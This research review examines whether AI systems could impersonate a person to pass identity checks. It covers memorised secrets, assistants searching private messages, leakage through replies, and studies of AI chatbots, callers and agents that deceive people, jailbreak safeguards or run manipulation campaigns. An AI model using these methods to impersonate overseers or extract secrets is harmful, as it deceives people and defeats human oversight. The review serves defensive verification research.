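No published study appears to have given a current model a real person's name and a set of security questions, then counted the correct answers. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) discuss the attack and suggest that a model could gather details about the victim from social media before guessing. They considered the attack technically feasible but did not carry it out, because they saw no easy way to run a realistic test ethically. The later work with consenting volunteers suggests a way to do so. The same volunteers could each write down ten questions they would trust, and the researchers could score the agent's answers to those questions instead of the facts it happened to find.

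*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) uses a model as the verifier instead of the impersonator. The model reads documents about the user, writes challenge questions from them and marks the replies by meaning instead of exact wording. With Llama 3.3, the system accepted 99.5% of correct answers phrased differently from the stored one, and its false acceptance rate was 0.1%. Marking by meaning would avoid false rejections like the "Central High School" one. Despite its low false acceptance rate, the system would still accept an impersonator that had looked up the right answer.

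In Chan and Chan's experiments, ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.3 both drew too many of their questions about a document from its beginning and end. Chan and Chan point out that if most questions come from the start, an adversary can more easily gather the relevant facts from outside sources. Their remedy is to split the document into sections and take the same number of questions from each. This makes the questions harder to predict, but if the document is Mara's CV, an adversary can still find the answers on her LinkedIn page.

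## What might a model already hold, from its training data or from access to private files?

An impersonator may already have access to the name of Mara's first school, either in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a mailbox that the model can search. These two sources put different secrets at risk. A model seldom learns a private detail from one sentence in its training data, but an assistant that can search Mara's messages can find it from a single mention.

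### Memorised text and extracted text

A language model learns by predicting each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Training software compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's weights to make the real one more likely. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, but the weights can also store particular passages in a way that lets the model reproduce them, which is called *memorisation*. *Extraction* means getting that text out by prompting the model.

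Some memorised text is practically impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on passages from books. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data. For some books, a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ was enough, which is so low that nobody could run the model often enough to see the passage appear.

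A model can also produce the right text without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text and found that it reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

Answers to security questions are usually shorter than ten tokens, which makes memorisation and prediction even harder to tell apart. A model that correctly names Mara's first school may have memorised a page about her, or it may have guessed the biggest school in her town. Either way, her colleague's question fails to distinguish her from the model. If a model gives a correct random code, there is much less doubt that it had seen the code, because a guess would almost never be right.

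### Exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted short random secrets, known as canaries, in a model's training data. They then measured how much easier the trained model made it to guess the secrets, and called this measure *exposure*.

Suppose the secret is a six-digit code. The tester puts each of the million possible codes into the same sentence, has the model score how likely each version is, and sorts the codes from most to least likely. The true code's place in that list is its rank. The formula is:

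exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The first term is the code's entropy, about 19.9 bits. The second is roughly the uncertainty that remains once the impersonator has the sorted list, so exposure measures how many bits the model has leaked.

| Rank of the true six-digit code | Exposure | Guesses needed, working down the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits | 1 |
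| 100 | 13.3 bits | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits | 1,000,000 |

A code that the model has never seen should be equally likely to rank anywhere in the list, which gives a median exposure of 1 bit. A code can have an exposure well below the maximum and still be unsafe. If a verifier allowed 100 attempts at a fixed code, an impersonator that worked down the list from the top would guess a code ranked 100th. Without the list, its chance would be one in 10,000.

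A model may not produce a secret when asked, even if the secret has high exposure. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the planted nine-digit number ranked first out of a billion and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. It began with a 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so taking the most likely digit at each step would have given a wrong number. Recovering the right one takes a more careful search that uses the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

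### Repetition, size and prompt length

Early experiments gave very different results depending on how much other text surrounded the secret. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing an invented social security number. Given the first few digits, the model completed the rest, even though it had only about 600,000 parameters, far too few to store the whole dataset.

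The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature, which Google had trained on the emails of millions of users. They inserted random phrases between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion text sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of phrases that appeared once. Even after 10,000 appearances, exposure reached only about 10 bits, too low for their extraction method to work. This is fairly reassuring for someone who once emailed a code to a colleague, although Smart Compose was tiny by today's standards.

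In later work on larger models, *The Secret Sharer*'s lead author and others found that memorisation increases with a model's capacity, the number of times a text appears in training, and the amount of context in the prompt, according to the summary in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). A prompt that reproduces the text just before a secret gives the model more to match, so someone who already has most of Mara's email is better placed to extract the code at the end of it than someone who has only her name.

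There are rough estimates of how much a model can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on random data, which has no general patterns to learn, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on this and an earlier estimate.

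If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for a model with 100 billion parameters, that model could store about 45 gigabytes. Its training text might be a thousand times larger, so the model couldn't store all of it. But it would have room for a six-digit code, which takes up only 20 bits, plus whatever links the code to Mara. If the model doesn't memorise the code, the reason is more likely to be that the code appears too rarely than that the model lacks space. Morris and colleagues found that once a model reaches capacity, it memorises less about individual examples and starts to generalise.

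### Extraction from commercial models

Popular books are near the other extreme from Mara's email, since many copies and quotations of them are online. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models.

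The figures don't rank the models fairly, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed. They do show that a company's safeguards may fail to stop a model from revealing memorised text. But most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised heavily. A model that retains so little of many published novels is unlikely to retain a line from a private email that appeared once in its training data. Consistent with this, most chatbots in *Profiling for Pennies* got no facts right about the computer scientists when they couldn't search.

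### Codes in emails used for training

What a model holds also depends on how a company uses private text in training. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an October 2026 paper by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a task. The task was to turn a rough email into a formal one, and each planted example included a sender's name and an invented four-digit code. There are 10,000 such codes, so exposure could be at most about 13.3 bits.

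In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, codes that appeared 16 times typically reached the maximum, and the model often produced them outright. Timing mattered as well. For codes that appeared eight times, moving those appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. In a list of 10,000 codes, this corresponds to a move from about 1,040th place to about 90th. (In another experiment, where the size of the training adjustments shrank towards the end, the latest codes were the least exposed.)

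Other secrets in the same data could also change the result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, on bank customers' queries. The median exposure of codes that appeared four times was 3.36 bits when every planted code appeared four times, but it reached the maximum when some other codes appeared more often. So there is no fixed number of repetitions below which a secret is safe.

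When the model could see the code in the email it was rewriting, it learned to copy the code and hardly associated it with the sender. Median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances in the banking data. When the researchers blanked the code out of the input but left it in the reply that the model had to learn, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

This could matter if Mara pasted a recovery phrase into a chatbot while asking for help with an email, and the company later fine-tuned a model on the conversation. If both her message and the reply contained the phrase, the model would mostly learn to copy it from the message. If a privacy filter removed the phrase from her message but missed it in the reply, the danger would be greater, because the model would have nothing to copy and would have to learn the phrase itself. The experiments apply only to the usual kind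 of fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reply and not the user's message. In the main phase of training, a model normally has to predict the entire document, including the first appearance of any code in it.

### Which secrets could be in the weights?

The weights are most likely to contain facts about Mara that many web pages repeat. Unless she is well known, they are more likely to contain her job title than her first school. They might also contain a prearranged secret if somebody publishes it, or if it appears repeatedly in logs that a company then uses for training, for example because it is in Mara's email signature or a team's standard instructions.

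A model cannot have memorised a phrase that Mara and her colleague spoke once and never wrote down, provided that nothing recorded or transcribed the conversation, because the phrase was never in its training data. A phrase they agreed on this week also cannot be in the weights of a model that finished training last month, even if Mara has since emailed it to ten people.

Mara can't find out whether a model holds her phrase by asking the model for it. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a text isn't evidence that the model never trained on it. It would be worse to type the phrase into a chatbot to see whether the chatbot recognises it, because that would put the phrase in another log.

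### What an assistant can read

An assistant with access to Mara's files can look up information it hasn't memorised. When it receives a request, software assembles the text the model will process, called its *context*, which can include much more than the request. A mail connector lets the model search an inbox, and similar tools search messages, calendars and documents. The results of each search go into the context, where the model can read them and decide whether to search again.

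Suppose an impersonator has this access and the colleague asks which restaurant they went to after a project review in Lisbon. The model can search for "Lisbon", find the date of the review, then look for bookings and messages from that evening. A single message naming the restaurant is enough. This works even if the dinner was last night and the model's training ended a year ago.

Many assistants also have a long-term memory that carries information between conversations and is separate from memorisation in the weights. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) defines it as pieces of earlier user input that a system saves and later supplies as context, word for word or in summary. If Mara once told her assistant about the dinner while asking for help with her expenses, the restaurant may be in its memory even if she later deletes the booking email.

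People may not see much reason to restrict a model's access to their chat histories. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. Most participants found at least one inference uncomfortable, but on average they were more curious than distressed. They were generally comfortable with the model's operator using such inferences, but less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. This was a small study of privacy attitudes, and participants weren't asked to imagine someone using their history to impersonate them.

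In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to imitate one person in chat by searching ten years of that person's messages. Their experiment doesn't show how well the system would answer shared-memory questions, because they steered players away from them. They worried that questions such as what one friend gave another for a birthday would make the game trivial.

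### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that gives ChatGPT access to a user's private messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on a Mac it can search texts in Apple Messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. It covers ordinary text messages as well as Apple's encrypted iMessages. According to *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (MacRumors, 2026), one of OpenAI's suggested prompts is to find birthdays in the user's messages and add them to a calendar. Banks and websites have long used birthdays to check identity.

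To use ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin, users must install it and grant several permissions, including Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read other apps' files. OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, and that it doesn't index or upload the whole history. Conversations with ChatGPT in the desktop app stay on the computer by default. If a user chooses to store one in the cloud, any messages quoted in it go there too and may inform ChatGPT's long-term memory. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that the plugin works only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, not in regular ChatGPT chats.

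These limits reduce the chance that OpenAI or someone who breaks into its servers will obtain Mara's texts. They protect less against an impersonator that controls the assistant, since it can make a request that requires her messages. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects messages in transit between devices and the assistant reads them after they arrive.

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, compared the plugin to spyware. His main complaint was that the other people in a conversation never agree to the access and don't find out about it. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought the comparison was too strong, because users have to turn the feature on, but he still saw "significant risk".

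For an identity check, this means Mara can't protect a shared memory by herself. Even if she refused to connect any assistant to her messages, an impersonator could read the same thread on her colleague's computer. In a group chat, access through any member's assistant would be enough.

The plugin can also send texts from the user's own account. MacRumors reports that, by default, the user has to approve each one. If Mara turned off the approval step, or approved messages without reading them, a text from her usual number would no longer show that she had written it.

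### What an assistant's replies give away

Even if an impersonator cannot read Mara's files, it may be able to write to an assistant that can. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what recipients can learn from an assistant's ordinary replies. They gave models the saved memories of ten invented people, adding records to each person's memories that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. Another model read only the reply and guessed what was private about the invented person.

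The researchers classed a leak as direct disclosure when a reply stated the fact, and as inferential leakage when the guesser worked it out. They scored only tasks that a reply could complete without using the sensitive records. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when the memory didn't contain it. Each figure in the table is the share of cases in which at least one of five replies leaked the fact, with inferential leakage based on the guesser's first choice.

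| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy prompt told the model not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needed. It nearly eliminated direct disclosure in three of the models, but the guesser could still often infer the fact (inferential leakage). For example, a reply might ask a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9% of cases, but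 inferential leakage only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

Few colleagues would check Mara's identity by asking about her blood pressure, so these percentages aren't the odds of passing a check. The study also used invented people and counted the worst of five replies, whereas a real recipient would usually see only one. Still, an outsider could learn private facts this way without breaking into anything. Travel plans might reveal a pet or a regular Thursday commitment, much as they reveal diabetes.

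Huang and colleagues left account credentials out of the study because credentials don't affect everyday choices. A random phrase doesn't affect them either, so an assistant that had the phrase in its memory would give no clues to it in its hotel requests, though it might still state the phrase outright.

### How saved memory fills up

An assistant's memory can accumulate facts that the user never meant to record. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent. The researchers kept summaries of the conversations in both conditions of the experiment, but the agent could read earlier summaries in only one. They measured how many attributes a model could correctly infer from the accumulated record.

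With all four models tested as the support agent, the record eventually revealed more when the agent could read it, and the gap generally grew over time. The agent's replies caused most of the difference. At the start of a conversation, users stated or confirmed an attribute in about 21% of their messages whether or not the agent had memory. After the agent replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages if it had memory and 12.1% if it didn't.

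In one simulated exchange, a user mentions changing shifts, and the agent saves this to its memory. In a later conversation, the agent gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which the agent also saves. Users can't easily break this loop, because correcting a wrong assumption reveals the right answer, while ignoring it leaves the error in memory.

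Most of the evidence comes from models playing users, who might be more obliging than real people. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight human participants, and a model inferred more new attributes for all eight when memory was on. When the researchers told the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes, the record revealed about as much as it did without memory, and the answers kept most of their improvement in quality.

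An impersonator that obtains such a record gets a convenient summary of Mara's life, along with any errors it contains. If the assistant once wrongly assumed she grew up in Dublin and she never corrected it, an impersonator relying on the record would give her colleague the wrong city.

### What outside services can see

An assistant also reveals something whenever it uses an outside service. To book a train, for instance, it has to send a route and a time. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, tested how much of a person's profile an observer could infer from such requests and their results, without seeing the conversation. They created 1,000 artificial users and had an agent carry out one task for each of them in travel, health, shopping and career learning, which produced 67,950 calls to real tools. Four models then tried to infer 17 attributes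 of each user.

The models got 26.25% of the attributes right on average from the record of one task, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without a record. Linking a user's four tasks raised the average to 32.77%. A company that handles all of an assistant's requests could therefore learn more than a single train-booking service could, but even with linked records the models got about two-thirds of the attributes wrong.

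The models did far worse on highly specific identifiers, getting 35 of 16,000 right, or about 0.2%. This figure is more relevant to most identity checks, which ask for an exact answer. Tool records might suggest that Mara travels for work or has a health condition, but they would rarely reveal a particular number or name, so they are much less useful to an impersonator than her inbox.

### What can Mara's colleague still ask?

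When a message arrives asking to restart the agent, Mara's colleague might check that it came from her by asking where they had dinner in Lisbon. A stranger's model would probably have to guess the restaurant. Mara's own assistant, or anyone who had taken control of it, could find the name in a booking confirmation, a card receipt or a text message. An assistant that can read her texts with her colleague could also find any other shared memory they have discussed there.

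A remark somebody made at the table would be a better choice, as long as neither of them repeated it in writing afterwards. The colleague can partly check this by searching their own messages before asking. An assistant with the same access could find anything that search turns up. But even if the search finds nothing, Mara may have messaged the remark to her sister that night, in a thread the colleague has never seen.

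The colleague should also avoid putting the answer in the question. "Was it Jonas who spilled the wine?" gives an impersonator a name and, if yes and no are equally likely, an even chance of guessing right.

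## Can a model persuade people to give the answer away?

If nobody wrote down the remark from the dinner in Lisbon, an impersonator can't find it by searching. But someone who was at the table might tell the impersonator about it, because people readily repeat a good story to anyone who seems interested. The impersonator might also persuade the questioner to let it through without learning the answer at all.

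An impersonator can therefore try to persuade either of two people. Mara, the overseer, knows the answer and may reveal it, perhaps weeks before the check and in a conversation about something else. In a relay, she reveals it during the check. Her colleague, the verifier, can decide whether to insist on an answer. If a claimant writes that she is about to board a flight and has no time for quizzes, and the colleague accepts this, the secret gives no protection, however good it is.

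Most experiments have studied people who give information away or do as a stranger asks. The clearest account of someone skipping an identity check comes from a lawsuit.

### Chatbots built to collect personal facts

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much personal information people give a chatbot secretly instructed to collect it. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of four sets of instructions with one of three open models. The benign version only chatted. The direct version asked for personal information at every turn. The "user-benefits" version first helped with whatever the user wanted, then asked for personal information. The "reciprocal" version did the same but also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

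The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected less than those two but significantly more than the benign ones. In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies the most effective, which fits their data only if effectiveness includes how participants felt. They rated the reciprocal chatbots as less of a privacy risk than the other malicious ones, and trusted them about as much as the benign ones.

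For an impersonator preparing for an identity check, the accuracy of the information matters more than the amount, since a false answer will fail. Many participants lied. The researchers took a sample of people who admitted giving false information and compared their chats with the details they had given the recruitment platform. They confirmed 40 cases, of which 33 involved the direct or user-benefits chatbots and only four the reciprocal ones. The reciprocal chatbots seem to have obtained fewer facts by showing sympathy, but more reliable ones.

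People were also much more likely to give personal details to a malicious chatbot than on a web form. More than 90% of those who talked to the chatbots gave some, compared with 24% of those offered a form that promised a more personalised chat in return.

Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. An outsider with a search agent could usually find these anyway. The chatbots also weren't trying to get any particular fact, and participants had no reason to think that anyone would use their answers to pose as them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot could get one specific memory out of someone who knew it was worth protecting. But it may understate what current models can do, because the largest model tested was Llama 3 70B, from 2024, and larger models in the study seemed to extract more without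 making users more wary.

### A week of friendly messages

Mara would probably tell more to someone she had been chatting with for a while. A friendly stranger with a plausible reason to write can also ask about her work trips, so an impersonator doesn't have to sound like anyone she knows at this stage.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied this kind of slow approach because romance scammers depend on it. They told 22 volunteers that they would text two people for a week as part of a study of how people form relationships online. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the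 AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The human partners were a fairly weak comparison. They came from the first author's university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far more desperate motives. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which could explain some of the gap. A sample of 22 people is too small to conclude that AI is two and a half times as persuasive as a person. But the volunteers didn't expect to be talking to an AI, and the agent kept up the pretence for a week using models that are now well behind the best available.

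The experiment tested whether people would install an app, not whether they would disclose a secret. The researchers' interviews are more relevant to identity checks. They spoke to 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. One said they had to find out a target's "key information" in the first few conversations, including name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies and daily schedule. The gang used it to decide whether the target was worth pursuing. Much of it would also help someone answer personal-fact questions.

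All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. This may change as models get cheaper.

### Phishing emails

A phishing message is designed to look legitimate so that the recipient will click a link, open a file or type in a password. Researchers usually count the clicks on the link.

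Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two groups in California, with each person receiving one to three. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of about 4.5% per email. Meta's models wrote the emails behind eight of the twelve clicks, but the numbers are too small to say much about which model is most dangerous.

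The trial didn't include emails written by human scammers, so it doesn't show whether AI made the messages more effective. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each link led straight to a page explaining the study, so we don't know how many of the twelve would have gone on to enter a password or the answer to a security question.

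An earlier trial did have comparison groups. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Heiding and others reported in 2024 that an automated system, which researched its targets online before writing to them, got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. It is unclear whether the personal research explains the difference between that 54% and the 11% in California, because the two trials involved different people and different emails, and neither set of figures isolates the effect of the research.

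Personal details seem to make a message look more innocent. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated a mixture of malicious and harmless emails without knowing that the study was about AI. Those who saw real phishing emails aimed at particular people rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than the harmless ones. Those who saw emails that a model had tailored using public social media data rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than the harmless ones. The participants were only giving opinions in a survey, and they didn't have to act on the emails and couldn't call the supposed senders.

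### Automated phone calls

A phone call gives the target less time to think, and the caller can respond to doubts. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested voice phishing, or *vishing*, with ViKing, a system that joined GPT-4-Turbo to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company and gave them a sheet of invented information, some of it confidential. Each participant took three calls from the system. Two callers made innocent requests. The third tried to get either the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password.

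Overall, 124 participants (52%) gave the third caller the requested information. They gave out the phone number most often (49 of 80), but 35 of 80 gave their username and password to a caller who claimed to be from IT support. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

The researchers gave four groups of 60 increasingly strong warnings. The table adds up their counts for the three kinds of information.

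| Instructions to participants | Disclosed | Refused | Deferred | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| The same, plus news that callers had already tricked the company | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

"Other" covers technical faults and three people who gave the caller false information. Those who deferred said they weren't authorised to help, and either offered to transfer the call to a colleague or told the caller to email the company. In the experiment, the system usually responded by hanging up.

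The general warning mostly produced deferrals. Refusals rose from 5 to 25 out of 60 only when participants had examples of what to protect. The researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the trend is strong. It suggests telling staff to "be careful" is less useful than telling them which questions they must never answer. A third of the most strongly warned group still disclosed the information.

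These rates are hard to apply to real life because the participants were role-playing. A participant who gave away an invented password lost nothing, and may have thought a good secretary should be helpful. The study also had no human caller for comparison. ViKing had obvious weaknesses by current standards. It often interrupted participants who were spelling out a password, and longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed.

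Later work suggests that people can't reliably recognize such a caller by voice. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard recordings of scam calls and judged whether each voice was human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to take hesitations and breathing as signs of a person, but some of the AI recordings included both. They also mistook some flat, clean recordings of real people for AI. The participants only listened, so the study doesn't show whether asking the caller a question would have helped them notice something odd.

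### A help desk that allegedly didn't ask

All the experiments so far concern people who hold information or can be talked into an action. Help desk staff are in the position of Mara's colleague, since they have to decide whether callers are the employees they claim to be.

In August 2023, intruders got into the network of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, claiming that Cognizant's staff had given passwords to a caller. The caller was human, and the account that follows rests mostly on Clorox's allegations.

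The Record reports Clorox's claim that it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without properly verifying their identity. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), staff were supposed to direct callers to an online verification tool. If it wasn't available, they were to ask for the name of the caller's manager and the caller's username in the tool, then send confirmation emails after the reset.

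Clorox alleges that none of this happened. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the lawsuit. In one, the caller says they can't connect because they have no password, and the help-desk worker answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" SecurityWeek reports that Clorox also says staff helped the intruder reset multi-factor authentication over several calls. This extra step, such as a code from a phone, is meant to protect an account when somebody has stolen the password.

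Cognizant disputes the blame. It says that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed.

If Clorox's account is right, the caller needed hardly any persuasion and no research into the employee's life. The prescribed questions might not have stopped a better-prepared caller, because an outsider can often look up a manager's name and may be able to work out a username. An email could have alerted the employee, but a thief who had just reset the password might have been able to read and delete it.

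The alleged reset of multi-factor authentication is the most worrying part for an overseer who relies on one-time codes. An impersonator can't guess Mara's code, but it can say that she has lost her phone. If it can then persuade somebody to switch the code off, the code no longer protects the account. An AI caller could also try the same story on every member of a help desk, at any hour, for about the price of the calls. Nobody has shown that this works better than a human doing the same, but an AI that makes many calls could get in even if most of them fail.

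### How AI companies test for manipulation

Developers run their own tests of whether their models can manipulate people. The easiest to run is a game between models, such as OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model tries to talk another into giving it money. The software developer Schmalbach, quoting OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card, reports that the model succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did well by asking for only two or three dollars.

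Researchers outside the companies use similar methods because they can run thousands of trials without deceiving anyone. For *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), researchers had a "ScamBot" and a "VictimBot" hold 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. They sorted the strategies both sides used and found that these resembled well-known patterns of human fraud.

The most elaborate recent test is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Anthropic sets two levels of concern for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the lower level if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches the higher level if it can run the whole deceptive operation with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and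 change people's beliefs over time without their noticing.

To test this, Anthropic put a version of the model without safeguards into simulated social media sites. The model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame divisions between groups, while the sites banned its accounts and limited its posts. It scored in the range for the higher level. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test appears to be saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told apart.

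Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 and had developed evaluations with human participants. In a March 2026 post, Google DeepMind (2026) called the new category exploratory and said these evaluations were the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

Only some companies treat persuasion as a major risk in its own right. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still includes it, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses. The risk ratings at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

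OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to help commit fraud. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts how often models try to persuade people of harmful things when asked. Both concern a model's willingness to comply. A model that usually refuses could still be very persuasive when someone gets around its safeguards.

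The companies' thresholds also concern large-scale harm. Google's framework defines harmful manipulation in terms of misuse that could "reasonably result in large scale harm". The April update added a tier of "tracked" capabilities for significant risks below the critical level, but Google has so far defined these levels only for weapons, AI research and misalignment. A model that could persuade one colleague not to ask the challenge question might fall far below a threshold meant for mass campaigns, even if the colleague then gave it control of a company's servers.

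### What a simulated target can't show

A simulated colleague has no career to worry about, isn't tired at the end of a shift, and has never met its boss, Mara. Career worries, tiredness and knowing Mara all affect whether a real employee waives a check. Someone may skip the question to avoid insulting her, or insist on it because the message doesn't sound like her. A researcher can write such details into the model's instructions, but the model would only be portraying a nervous employee, and real ones may behave differently.

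A simulated success rate could be higher or lower than the rate with people, so it can't serve even as an upper or lower limit. Models are trained to be agreeable and helpful, so they may give in more easily than people do. But they are also trained on a great deal of text about fraud, and may recognise a familiar trick that would fool a busy person. They also respond consistently, so an attacking model can find a weakness in one simulated target and exploit it repeatedly, as GPT-4.5 may have done with its small requests.

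Trials with people avoid this problem, but so far they have measured other things, such as clicks, installed apps, disclosed facts and levels of trust. None put someone in the position of Mara's colleague, who asks a question the claimant can't answer and has the power to waive the question. The 48 people who fended off ViKing's caller come closest, but they were protecting information, not checking who the caller was.

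In some newer tests, an AI agent must resist the persuasion. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes attacks that unfold over several messages, and scores them by the actions the agent takes and the money it loses. *Aegis* (2026) includes a simulated IT help desk, very close to the Clorox case, where a voice agent can check a caller's email address and security answer and can reset passwords. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents that handle customers' calls, and one measure is whether the agent respects a restriction on account access. The paper notes that this is different from measuring successful authentication.

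A direct test with people would be fairly easy to design. Volunteers could play help-desk staff who are told to ask a fixed question before any reset. They would take calls from genuine users, human impostors and AI impostors, without being told which was which. The researchers would record whether the volunteer asked the question, whether the caller answered it, changed the subject or offered an excuse, and whether the volunteer went ahead with the reset without an answer. The callers would need to include genuine users who had forgotten the answer, because they are the reason staff are allowed to make exceptions.

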